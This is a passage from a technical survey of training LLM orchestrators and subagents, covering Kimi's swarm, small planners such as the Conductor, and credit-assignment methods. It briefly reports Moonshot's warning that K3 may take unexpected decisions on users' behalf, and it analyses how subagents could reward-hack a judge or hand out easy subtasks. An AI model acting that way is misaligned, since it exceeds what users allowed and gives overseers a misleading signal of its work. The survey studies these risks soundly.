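The large BrowseComp gain comes mostly from a weak baseline. K2.5's context holds about 256,000 tokens, and in the single-agent run that scored 60.6, Moonshot counted every question on which the agent exceeded this limit as a failure. The swarm rarely hits the limit in the same way because each subagent has its own context. Moonshot also tested a single agent with discard-all, a crude remedy in which the harness deletes the agent's history once it passes a certain length and lets the agent continue. That agent scored 74.9, which reduces the swarm's advantage from 17.8 points to 3.5. Moonshot ran BrowseComp only once in each setting.

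The swarm was still faster. Kimi Team found that it reached higher accuracy than discard-all in fewer critical steps, about 40% fewer according to the help page. The same page lists BrowseComp scores of 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm. These are far below the published results, and the page does not identify the model or limits used to produce them.

The single agent on WideSearch had no context management either, and Kimi Team gives no score for this benchmark with it added. Kimi Team says that the in-house benchmark's tasks explicitly reward parallel decomposition, and those involving bulk downloading and long-document reading closely resemble the tasks Moonshot used for training. The in-house result therefore shows that the orchestrator learned what Moonshot set out to teach it, but gives little evidence of how the swarm would do on other work.

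The biggest gap in the evidence is total computation. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, but each subagent could take up to 100, so ten subagents could make 1,000 tool calls between them. Moonshot doesn't publish how many tokens the swarm or the single agent used, but it tells customers that a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task. Some of the gain may come simply from more searches, and only a comparison at equal budget could rule that out.

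The two arrangements in the table also had different system prompts, though this may matter little. The single agent's prompt described the problem as very difficult and required it to use tools. The swarm's prompt emphasized efficiency and introduced the subagent tools.

Kimi Team does not report the most useful comparison for judging learned orchestration, which is how K2.5 would have done with the same two delegation tools but without PARL. The published results compare a trained team with a lone agent, so any gain, including the 3.5 points on BrowseComp, could come from having subagents or from learning to direct them.

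Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps by repeating the training. Moonshot released K2.5's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the finished orchestrator and count its tokens. But the company has not disclosed the values of λ₁ and λ₂, the schedule for lowering them, the formulas for the two bonuses, the sizes of the frozen subagents, or the limit on critical steps during training. Another laboratory could copy PARL's design from the published account, but it would have to find these settings itself.

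### The later Kimi models

Kimi K2.6 followed in April 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, it can run up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, compared with 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5. The help page also links K2.6 to PARL, but Moonshot does not say in either source whether it changed the reward, the tasks or the frozen subagents. The page repeats K2.5's best result of 4.5 times faster. The larger swarm may come from more training, a harness with higher limits, or both.

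K2.6 also introduced Claw Groups, in which the orchestrator coordinates human participants and agents that users bring, which can run on any model and any device. It assigns tasks according to each agent's skills and tools, and reassigns them when an agent fails or stalls. PARL trained K2.5's orchestrator on subagents that Moonshot had chosen. In a Claw Group, the orchestrator may have to direct agents unlike any used in its training, and Moonshot gives no test results of this.

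The BrowseComp scores show how the swarm's advantage has developed:

| Model | One agent, no context management | One agent, with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| K2.6 | not given | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| K3 | 90.4 | 91.2 | not given |

With K2.6, the swarm led the single agent by 3.1 points, slightly less than with K2.5, although it could use three times as many subagents. On WideSearch, a single K2.6 agent scored 80.8, more than K2.5's swarm. Its harness kept only the latest tool results once the context grew too long, which the single K2.5 agent's harness had not done.

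Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (July 2026) reports that a single K3 agent scored 90.4 on BrowseComp, above the K2.6 swarm, using a million-token context without any context management. K3 also has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.5, so the longer context can't explain all of the improvement. Still, one of Moonshot's main arguments for the swarm was that separate contexts let a team handle more material than one agent could, and on BrowseComp at least, a newer model no longer needed a team for that. The result doesn't affect the argument that a swarm is faster, and Moonshot still uses subagents with K3. In one example, more than 20 of them worked at the same time on an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events.

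Moonshot trained K3 differently. In *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, genaiassembling explains that the company trained nine separate teacher models, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, and then combined them into one. In *Kimi K3*, Diogenes and Oratis identify the final stage as on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own attempts and is trained to make choices closer to those the teachers would have made at the same points. If an agentic teacher had learned to direct subagents, the student could have picked up the skill without going through PARL itself, but it is unclear whether that happened.

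Moonshot AI warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it runs into a small problem or an ambiguous request, because its training emphasised long and difficult tasks. The company advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the system prompt or AGENTS.md, the same kind of file that contained the rule about large videos in the *Wukong* run.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, the newest model in the series, in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with further post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3, so its improvements probably come more from training than from size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* highlights advances in coding, 3D modelling and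 financial research. Better coding or research could make K3.1 Pro a better orchestrator or subagent even if Moonshot did not train it further to delegate.

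## Training small models to direct larger ones

Kimi K2.5 was a capable model before Moonshot trained it to direct a swarm of subagents. Some other orchestrators have only 4 to 8 billion parameters and would fail at most of the tasks they hand out. They plan the work and assign it to larger models, called workers. The workers often belong to other companies, which let customers send text and read replies but not change the weights, so training can improve only the orchestrator.

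*TRINITY* (2025), one such system, is designed on the principle that a coordinator need not be as capable as the agents it directs. If that is right, a model can learn to plan separately from learning to do the work itself, and a small planner could help larger models perform better.

### The Conductor's three lists

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to direct seven workers. Three were leading commercial models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). The other four were open models of around 30 billion parameters, with one model counted twice because it was used in two modes.

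The Conductor reads a question, reasons briefly and writes three lists of equal length, with up to five entries each. The first list assigns a worker to each step. The second gives each worker a subtask in ordinary language. The third determines whether each worker sees the earlier subtasks and answers. In one example, a user wants a program that counts the stretches of a list that contain every distinct value in the list. The Conductor assigns model 2 to develop an efficient algorithm, then assigns model 0 to implement it in Python with access to model 2's answer. The harness runs the steps in order and returns the last worker's answer to the user.

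The Conductor writes the whole plan before any work begins, so the second subtask can't depend on what the first worker finds. AOrchestra's orchestrator, by contrast, could change its next brief after reading a report. A later variant of the Conductor can read the final answer and write a second plan. This raised its score on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but made no difference on competition mathematics.

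### A reward in two steps

A plan earns 0 if the harness can't read the lists, 0.5 if the plan runs but the answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. The Conductor writes 64 plans for each question. As in PARL, the training program compares each reward rᵢ with the average, but it also divides by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose 16 of the 64 plans lead to a right answer and the other 48 run but fail. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so each successful plan gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Moonshot had to add a bonus for starting subagents, but the Conductor needs none because it cannot answer by itself. The reward also does not discourage long plans, yet the trained Conductor uses only three steps on average.

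Training took 200 rounds of 256 plans on two GPUs, not counting the workers' computation. Early on, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but rarely had workers check each other. By the end, it was assigning workers to plan, prompting workers to show their reasoning, and adding steps to verify and refine answers. It typically used one or two workers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and three or four on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. In its best approach on LiveCodeBench, Gemini and Claude planned, and GPT-5 wrote the final code.

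The Conductor was given examples of checking, although Nielsen and colleagues describe these strategies as emerging from the reward. Its prompt includes a suggestion that a worker could refine an earlier solution, along with four sample plans, some with a verification step. Without the samples, the trained Conductor scored 54.9% on LiveCodeBench instead of 64.3%. The samples came from earlier training runs of the Conductor, so reinforcement learning may have helped produce them.

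### Against its workers and hand-built pipelines

With the workers allowed to reason as long as they liked, the Conductor scored higher than each of them:

| | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.5 | 77.7 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2 | 84.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 90.8 |
| Conductor | 83.9 | 87.5 | 93.3 |

The margins over the best worker are small. AIME has 30 questions, so a lead of 2.5 points is less than one question.

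The lead on AIME grew to 20 points when Nielsen and colleagues limited the workers to short answers and minimal reasoning, as they had in training. A separate planning or checking step probably helps more when each worker has little room to think. Under similar limits, allowing Gemini answers five times as long was enough to raise its average on four other benchmarks from 64.1 to 67.6.

The Conductor averaged 72.35 on those four benchmarks. Mixture-of-Agents, a fixed pipeline in which seven workers answer and an eighth call merges their answers, averaged 62.1. Its merging model was chosen at random and was often misled by the weaker workers. MasRouter, which assigns models to roles in patterns designed by people, averaged 56.9. Nielsen and colleagues' cost table lists about 2.4 cents a question for the Conductor, 4.9 for Mixture-of-Agents and 1.3 for MasRouter. The table contradicts their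 claim that all but one of the rival pipelines cost more than the Conductor. The Conductor used fewer tokens than MasRouter, but presumably more of them came from expensive models.

### Putting a price on each call

The Conductor's reward ignores what the workers charge. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, included money and time in the reward for an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters. It works one turn at a time, choosing between a web search, a piece of code and a call to another model. The reward for an attempt is

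R = M · P if the attempt solves the task, and 0 otherwise

M lists whether the attempt succeeded, what it cost, how long it took and how often it used each tool. The training program rescales each measurement so that the worst of the attempts at the same task gets 0 and the best gets 1, with cheaper and faster counting as better. P holds the user's weight for each measurement, and R is the weighted sum of the rescaled measurements.

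Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else 0. One attempt succeeds for 10 cents, another succeeds for 30 cents, and a third fails for 5 cents. Their rewards are 1.4, 1.0 and 0, so the orchestrator gains nothing by failing cheaply. If every attempt succeeds, the accuracy term drops out, and the rewards differ only because of cost.

The results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, separate the effect of access to strong workers from the effect of training. The costs are averages across this benchmark and a second one.

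| Planner | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, search and code only | 4.7 | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, other models added | 30.6 | 27.6 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, other models added, after training | 37.1 | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5, search and code only | 35.1 | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5, other models added | 21.2 | 17.8 cents |

Access to other models added 25.9 of the small model's 32.4 extra points. Training added the other 6.5 and cut the cost by two thirds. The model called GPT-5 about six times per task before training and only 1.6 times afterwards. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) reports a similar pattern with the same small model on tasks that mix text with other media. Placing the untrained model in a framework with specialised subagents raised its accuracy from 12.5% to 26.3%, and with ordinary reinforcement learning accuracy reached only 27.7%.

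### ParaManager and parallel calls

Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained an even smaller planner, ParaManager, with 4 billion parameters. It works in up to twelve rounds, making up to four calls at once in each and receiving the results before it plans the next. The calls go to basic tools or to agents with set jobs, such as writing code or reviewing an argument. These agents run on three models of 20 to 30 billion parameters.

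ParaManager first learned to imitate 4,470 successful runs by a larger model, selected to favor runs that had recovered from a failed call. It then underwent reinforcement learning on 3,742 mathematics problems. Without the imitation stage, the planner wrote too many calls that the harness could not run, and during training it drifted toward answering in a single turn without tools.

The reward is the sum of up to one point each for a correct answer, valid formatting, diversity and efficiency. Half of the diversity point requires an average of at least 1.25 calls per round, and the other half requires at least three different tools. Unlike ToolOrchestra's bonuses, these do not depend on success. A correct answer that uses two tools, one call at a time, can earn 3 points, the same as a wrong answer with full points for formatting, diversity and efficiency. Even so, Yuan and colleagues found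 that accuracy levelled off earlier and lower without the diversity bonus.

ParaManager averaged 70.5% on eight benchmarks. Without tools, the best worker scored 62.1% in a single attempt, and another scored 66.9% when it took a majority vote over eight attempts. Most of the gain was in mathematics. On the newer of two sets of programming problems, ParaManager scored 41.5%, below the 42.1% that one of its workers scored alone. When it directed three larger models that it had never directed in training, it averaged 86.5% in mathematics, against 84.9% for the best of them with majority voting.

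### Choosing the worker or splitting the task

Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor without written subtasks. It still chose the workers and what each could see, but every worker received the same instruction, "Solve the user question". Their published scores allow a rough division of the gain on the four benchmarks:

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best single worker, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.14 |
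| Best worker for each benchmark | 68.48 |
| Conductor without written subtasks | 70.46 |
| Full Conductor | 72.35 |

More than half of the 8.2-point gain could come from knowing which worker suits which kind of problem. Another 2 points come from finer choices and from letting workers see each other's answers, and the last 1.9 come from written subtasks. About three quarters of that 1.9 comes from programming, where subtasks raised the score from 58.6 to 64.3. Without subtasks, the Conductor barely beat GPT-5 alone, which scored 57.5 in programming.

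In a second test, GPT-5 replaced every worker. On three other benchmarks, GPT-5 averaged 68.6 alone, 69.8 when it carried out the Conductor's plans, and 72.9 when the Conductor could use all the workers. Here too, access to different workers helped more than the plan did.

ParaManager also lost 4.9 points when it could use only one worker model. But it may not have been matching workers to subtasks very closely, because after training it divided its calls almost equally among the three models, as a random choice would. Much of its delegation repeated work instead of splitting it. About a fifth of its calls went to a tool that samples four solutions to the whole problem, and another fifth went to the reviewer. In one published example, it sent a competition problem to two agents, both of which answered 55, and then ordered a recalculation and a review before accepting the answer.

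Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two later products that direct GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fugu picks one worker for each input without writing subtasks. Fugu-Ultra, a successor to the Conductor, writes plans of up to five steps.

| Benchmark | Best worker | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 69.2 | 59.0 | 73.7 |
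| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 78.2 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 88.5 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.3 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.9 | 60.1 | 58.7 |

Each product beat the best worker on seven of the eleven benchmarks that Sakana AI reports, so choosing workers without writing plans is often enough to outperform the best one. Fugu can also switch workers between the turns of a long task, which helped it on Terminal-Bench. The product that writes plans had its largest lead over Fugu on SWE-Bench Pro. Part of that gap comes from Fugu choosing badly, since it scored 10 points below its own best worker, and the two products' different training may also have contributed.

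The evidence for splitting is stronger in *E³-Orch* (2026), whose orchestrator plans one milestone at a time. Making it plan the whole task at the start lowered scores by 6.0 points in mathematics, 5.8 in simulated physical tasks and 3.9 in research. Some of this loss may come from planning too early, which is also a weakness of the Conductor's design.

All of these comparisons are averages over many tasks. To find out which decision mattered in a single plan, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, change one part of it and run it again. They may replace a worker's specific duty with a generic one, give the step to a weaker model, or hide an earlier answer. The difference in reward,

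ΔR = R(original plan) − R(changed plan),

becomes a training signal for that part alone. The method costs an extra run for each comparison, and a single comparison can still mislead because a worker may answer differently the second time.

### How separable planning is

GPT-5's results show that a model can do a task well and still be bad at directing other models to do it. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 14 points lower when it could call other models, because it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5 mini. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 82.9 alone, but in the Conductor's framework it scored 67.4 when it directed three strong workers and 50.9 when it directed all seven.

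Some of the benefit of training comes from familiarity with particular workers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training, directed the three strong workers as well as the Conductor did on science and mathematics questions, and fell behind only in programming. The Conductor's prompt identifies workers only by number, but the Conductor had 200 rounds of training to learn what each worker was good at. An untrained planner with the same prompt would have had to guess. But ToolOrchestra's planner also did better than untrained planners with workers it had never used, when given written descriptions of their strengths. It scored 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 17.8 for the best untrained planner, which suggests that it had learned something more general about delegation.

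Writing good subtasks seems to depend more on general ability than choosing workers does. A Conductor with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same workers as the 7-billion version but scored lower on LiveCodeBench, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to worse instructions. In one plan for a mathematics problem, the smaller model told the first worker to give its answer without explanation, so the next worker had no reasoning to check.

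The Conductor also leaves much of the hard planning to its workers. In the list-counting example, it left model 2 to devise the algorithm. For one difficult programming problem, the five steps it gave workers were to understand the problem, analyse it, develop a strategy, implement it and test it. These steps would suit almost any programming task and resemble the fixed phases of ChatDev. Sometimes the Conductor assigns Gemini to write the subtasks and direct the other models, which Nielsen and colleagues call "task abdication", so a weak planner may give control to a stronger worker.

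## Training the orchestrator and its subagents together

Freezing the subagents keeps training simple, but they never get better at the jobs the orchestrator gives them. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes two objections to the frozen design that Kimi Team chose for K2.5. One is that the orchestrator and its subagents can't adapt to each other. If the subagents handle long lists badly, the orchestrator can only learn to send shorter ones. The other is that if the developer runs the updated model in both roles after training, the new subagents may behave differently from the frozen ones the orchestrator trained with. Keeping the old weights for the subagents would avoid this, but would require running two models.

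Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Mosaic*, measured how much training each role contributes in *WideSeek-R1*. They trained one model with 4 billion parameters to be both orchestrator and subagent, then put the untrained version back into one role at a time. On WideSearch, the system scored 31.2 with the untrained model in both roles and 40.0 with the trained one. Using the trained model in either role alone brought similar gains, though trained subagents helped more than a trained orchestrator with getting complete rows of a table right. Both roles had learned together before the swap, so this isn't an exact test of freezing one of them, but it suggests that training only the orchestrator would have missed much of the improvement.

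Training the subagents along with the orchestrator makes credit assignment harder, because the training program has to decide how much of the team's reward to assign to each subagent. Zhang describes frozen subagents as the most common arrangement, the one that takes the least compute, and the safest for credit assignment.

### One result for every agent

The simplest rule gives every agent the same share. This is the group-relative advantage, the standardised score that the Conductor's training also used.

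Suppose a team attempts the museum task four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Under shared credit, the training program applies each attempt's advantage to everything the agents wrote in it. Careful work in the second attempt therefore gets −1, and a wrong date in the fourth attempt gets +1 even though the orchestrator had to correct it.

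With enough attempts, these mistakes mostly cancel out. Teams with careful subagents succeed more often than teams with careless ones, so on balance training favours careful work. Xu and colleagues chose shared credit for WideSeek-R1 because they worried that a more complex scheme would invite reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task any better. They also divide each attempt's weight equally among its agents, so that attempts with many subagents don't dominate training. As a result, the orchestrator's own decisions get only an eleventh of the weight in an attempt with ten subagents.

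When an orchestrator and its subagents share a reward, a low score doesn't show whether the plan was bad or a subagent made an error. Developers have the same problem when they look for faults in a finished system.

### Long runs and untried alternatives

Longer runs need more attempts for luck to cancel out. A run yields one reward whether it contains ten decisions or 1,500, and shared credit spreads that reward evenly. Zhang gives the example of a critic who saves a run of 1,500 steps by warning once that a plan will not work. That warning gets the same credit as the routine messages around it. As the number of decisions grows, the effect of a typical one becomes harder to tell from luck. As a rough statistical guide, detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many attempts.

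Zhang gives no rate for this weakening, because it depends on the task and on how the training program estimates the average. He cites *Dr. MAS*, which documents unstable training when a standard single-agent method was applied unchanged to teams. He also notes that most academic methods train on runs of up to about 100 decisions, while Moonshot reports runs of up to 1,500 steps for K2.5. Published results may therefore make credit assignment look easier than it is in large systems.

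His other problem concerns the decision to start a subagent. Its effect is

E[R | G, start] − E[R | G, do not start]

where R is the final reward and G is the trace up to that decision. A finished run shows only one side of this difference. Comparing all the runs that used a subagent with all those that did not would be misleading. An orchestrator that delegates mainly on hard tasks will fail more often when it delegates, even if every subagent helps.

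The difference between delegating and not delegating can be estimated if the orchestrator makes both choices from the same point. At the start of a task, all attempts have the same prompt, and some may delegate at once while others don't. As the attempts continue, their histories diverge, so later choices are no longer made from the same point. Late in training, the orchestrator may delegate so reliably that even the comparison at the start is no longer possible.

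Zhang calls both problems informal observations and proves neither. The argument about untried alternatives rests almost entirely on logic, but how quickly credit weakens in practice is an empirical question, and his survey doesn't measure it.

One remedy is to run the alternative decisions too. *E³-Orch* (Chen et al.) describes a training method that splits a run at orchestration decisions, so that several continuations share the same history. It compares them by performance, cost and whether the plan was complete enough to carry out. The subagents stay frozen, so the training improves only the orchestrator's choices.

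### A judge for each report

Wu and colleagues keep the team's result as the only reward but use a judge to decide which subagents share in it. Their method, LEAD-RL, trains one policy as both orchestrator and subagent, with different instructions for each role. The orchestrator can run searches itself or start up to 16 subagents per attempt. The team attempts each question four times, and the orchestrator always receives the full group-relative advantage.

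The judge is DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model. It reads each subagent's report together with the question, the correct answer, the brief and extracts from what the subagent's tools returned. It does not see the team's final answer or whether that answer was right. It gives the report one of three labels:

- A helpful report contains accurate, supported information that advances the research, which includes ruling out a plausible wrong answer.
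- A harmful report makes a confident claim that would mislead the orchestrator.
- Everything else is neutral, including failed searches, duplicated work and a correct guess without evidence. A label also becomes neutral if the judge puts its own confidence below 0.8.

The label then acts as a gate on the team's advantage, A. A helpful report receives max(A, 0), a neutral one receives A, and a harmful one receives min(A, 0). In the four attempts above, this gives:

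| Label | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The judge can set a subagent's share to zero but can't change its sign. A subagent that does faultless work in a failed attempt therefore receives neither a penalty nor a reward, so training does not make that work more likely.

The training program then multiplies these numbers by a weight, which falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training, and divides by the number of subagents whose share is not zero. Suppose an attempt with five subagents fails early in training. If all five reports are neutral, each subagent gets −0.08. If two reports are helpful, the subagents that wrote them get 0 and the other three get about −0.13 each. The total penalty is the same in both cases, so protecting some subagents increases the penalty for the rest.

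One published run shows the kind of subagent work that the judge is meant to credit. The task was to find the total extras (runs not credited to a batter) in an unnamed 1980s cricket match, described by clues such as a rare type of dismissal. The orchestrator picked five possible matches and sent each to a different subagent with the same checklist. Four subagents ruled out their matches, and the fifth reported 20 extras in one innings and 14 in the other. The orchestrator rechecked that match and answered 34. If it had added the numbers wrongly, shared credit would have penalised all five subagents. Under LEAD-RL, the judge could still have labelled all five reports helpful, even though four covered the wrong match.

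### What judged credit changed

Wu and colleagues compared four versions of a model called Ling-3-Flash on BrowseComp. The starting version had learned to delegate by imitating examples, and the other three added reinforcement learning. In this comparison, "critical steps" means the number of tool calls along the longest chain.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) | Critical steps |
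|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 403 |
| Orchestrator only, subagents frozen | 70.4 | 27.4 | 11.2 | 422 |
| Both roles, shared credit | 71.0 | 21.2 | 13.8 | 323 |
| Both roles, judged credit | 73.5 | 31.5 | 9.9 | 244 |

The third row is consistent with the worry about shared credit. Training the subagents on the team's result made helpful reports rarer and harmful ones slightly more common, while judged credit did the opposite. But the percentages come from the same labelling scheme that LEAD-RL used in training, so some improvement was to be expected.

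Judged credit produced only small gains in accuracy, which is a more independent test. On BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the model trained with judged credit answered about 32 more correctly than the one trained with shared credit, and about 13 more than the imitation-only model. Each version has only one score, so a lead of 13 questions could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from imitation, which had already raised accuracy from 58.0% to 72.5%.

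The reduction in steps is much larger. Imitation had lengthened the longest chain from 251 steps to 403, and LEAD-RL cut it to 244 without losing accuracy. Total work also seems to have fallen, from roughly 540 steps for the imitation-only model to 420 for LEAD-RL, estimated by multiplying the critical steps by the reported parallel speedup. The reward has no term for the amount of work. Wu and colleagues suggest that reliable reports spare the orchestrator from repeating searches, but they did not measure this.

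The LEAD-RL run also lasted longer, with 60 recorded weight updates compared with about 35 for each of the other two. This could explain some of its lead in accuracy, but not the shorter chains, which were already visible at update 30. At that point, the runs with shared and judged credit both had about 55% accuracy on training questions, with 226 and 132 critical steps respectively.

These results are some evidence against freezing the subagents, since training only the orchestrator lowered accuracy and lengthened the runs. But shared credit also lowered accuracy, so the problem may be partly that the training was short and began from an already strong starting point. Moonshot trained K2.5 on different tasks, with temporary bonuses and a limit on critical steps. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the gate matters, because Wu and colleagues did not test protecting helpful reports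 separately from withholding credit from harmful ones.

Training made delegation more useful. Before training, Ling-3-Flash scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with subagents. After imitation and LEAD-RL, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents, while the team used only about 2% more tokens per question than before.

### One run, several training segments

Joint training also needs a way to feed a branching run into software that takes a single sequence of text. In *Mosaic*, Xu and colleagues turn a run with M subagents into M + 1 training segments, one for the orchestrator and one for each subagent. The orchestrator's segment contains its briefs and the reports it received, and a subagent's segment contains only its own brief, searches and report. In each segment, the training program updates the policy only on text that that segment's agent wrote. The orchestrator can start subagents up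 to ten times, with at most three each time, so one run can produce as many as 31 segments.

Xu and colleagues call shared credit "broadcasting", because it copies the run's advantage to every segment. Mosaic makes two adjustments to it.

The first depends on how many segments the run used. Among successful runs at the same task, it increases the advantage of those with fewer segments. Among failed runs, it reduces the penalty for those with more, because a run that gave up early may not have searched enough. The change is at most 20%, so a failed run's advantage always stays below a successful one's. If the successful runs among the four attempts above used two and six subagents, and the failed ones used one and four, the advantages become +1.2 and +0.8 for the successes and −1.2 and −0.8 for the failures.

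The second adjustment uses the measure of a report's value described earlier, which is how much more likely the correct answer becomes once the orchestrator has read the report. The training program compares this gain with the average for segments of the same type and adds a tenth of the standardised difference to the subagent's score. The adjustment can't turn a penalty into a reward, but a report whose gain is one standard deviation above average raises a subagent's score in a failed run from −1 to −0.9.

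The results on BrowseComp give little support to joint training with subagents. All the models below began as the same small model.

| Training | Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Single agent | 31.99 |
| Single agent | With subagents | 31.91 |
| With subagents, broadcasting | With subagents | 31.44 |
| With subagents, Mosaic | With subagents | 32.46 |

Mosaic beat a model that trained and worked alone by 0.47 points, or about six questions, and beat broadcasting by about 13 questions. It also used fewer segments than broadcasting, 3.77 per run against 4.43. By the measure above, 51% of its segments made the correct answer more likely, compared with 41% under broadcasting and 27% before training.

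With compaction, Mosaic's lead over broadcasting was larger, at 3.55 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that compaction forms a chain in which each segment leads to the next, whereas a subagent's report may affect several later decisions. The report's immediate effect on the answer may then be a poor guide to its real contribution.

A simpler explanation is possible. The harness waits for all the subagents started together and returns their reports in a single message. Mosaic measures the orchestrator's context before they start and after that message arrives, so three subagents working at once would apparently all get the same score. If so, the score could distinguish a useful group of subagents from a useless one, but not identify a weak member within a group.

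### What a subagent is rewarded for

Two other methods reward subagents for something besides the team's result. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single agent that can open a branch for a subtask, finish it and keep only a summary. A branch works much like a subagent, except that branches take turns and can see the earlier context. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, reads the brief and the summary and judges whether the branch did anything outside its assignment. If it did, the reward for everything in that branch drops by 0.2, though never below zero. In the four-attempt example, a branch that went outside its assignment in a successful run gets +0.6 instead of +1. In a failed run, a branch gets −1 whether or not it kept to its assignment.

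Together with penalties for failed tool calls and for doing too much work outside branches, this rule raised accuracy on a research benchmark from 56.7% to 62.0%, or about eight more correct answers on its 150 questions. The rule could also train the wrong behavior when the brief is wrong. In the zodiac run, the first brief gave the wrong catalogue numbers, and a subagent that looked beyond them might have lost credit for leaving its assignment.

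Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, instead score every agent on its own subtask. Their agents can start copies of themselves, which can start further copies, and all of them run on one policy. The reward for an agent is

R = s + λ · (average s of the subagents it started)

where s is its own success, from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.4, an agent that solves its task while three of its four subagents succeed earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. The training program then subtracts the average reward that the top-level agents earned in the other attempts. In the second of the four attempts, which failed, that average is 2/3. A subagent there that solved its own subtask, and started no others, gets 1 − 2/3, or about +0.33.

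This design can reinforce good work even when the team fails, but it needs a way to check every subtask. Gandhi and colleagues used a crafting game, where a program can check whether an agent made the item it was asked for. After training on items that take four to six levels of crafting, the model could handle harder ones by delegating up to ten levels deep. WideSeek-R1 disabled this kind of nesting because it made training unstable. For questions about long documents, Gandhi and colleagues had no exact check and used GPT-5 mini as a judge.

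The next table applies each method to the same four attempts. The *Mosaic* figures are for reports one standard deviation better or worse than average and leave out the adjustment for the number of segments. The LEAD-RL figures hold if the judge labels both reports correctly, and those for Gandhi and colleagues hold if the check is exact. The methods use different scales, so the signs of the figures matter more than their sizes.

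| Method | Faultless report, failed team | Misleading report, successful team |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, WideSeek-R1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sun and colleagues, Context-Folding | −1 | +1, or +0.6 if it strayed |
| Xu and colleagues, Mosaic | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, LEAD-RL | 0 | 0 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | +0.33 | −0.33 |

WideSeek-R1 rewards each subagent when its team succeeds. Team success is what the user wants and is hard to fake, but it is a poor measure of any one subagent's work. The exact checks in the crafting game reward a subagent for correct answers. But a correct answer gets the same reward whether the brief was useful or pointless, so only the agent that wrote the brief has a reason to avoid pointless work. With the bonus for successful subagents, even that agent can gain by handing out easy subtasks. Gandhi and colleagues left the bonus out of the crafting experiments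 because the model already delegated often enough.

A judge can assess work that has no exact check, but the subagent may learn to satisfy the judge. Zhang warns that each added reward gives a policy something new to exploit, and that a judge and a policy from the same model family may drift together. LEAD-RL reduces this risk by using a judge from another family, giving it the correct answer, and allowing it only to cancel credit. Its subagents could still learn to write reports that look helpful, because they escape blame for such reports when the team fails. The judge sees at most 8,000 characters of evidence for each report, so it may miss a page that contradicts the subagent's claim.

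## Teams that organise themselves without an orchestrator

Even when subagents learn alongside their orchestrator, the orchestrator still writes the briefs and reads the reports. An alternative design has no orchestrator. Researchers start a group of agents on the same task, give them a way to exchange messages, and let them divide the work themselves.

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train teams that organise themselves without an orchestrator. They apply the bitter lesson to how a team is organised, and borrow an old objection to planned economies, that no planner could gather what the people doing the work knew. They argue that a team free to organise itself should learn to create a leader if having one is the best way to do a task.

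### Identical agents with a message tool

An s³ team is N copies of one policy, with no roles or turn order. Each agent works on its own copy of the task, in its own context, with a limit on how many tokens it can write. It can send a message to one teammate or to all of them. When a message arrives, the harness notifies the recipient but shows the text only if the recipient asks for it, so agents can ignore each other. They never see each other's reasoning or tool results.

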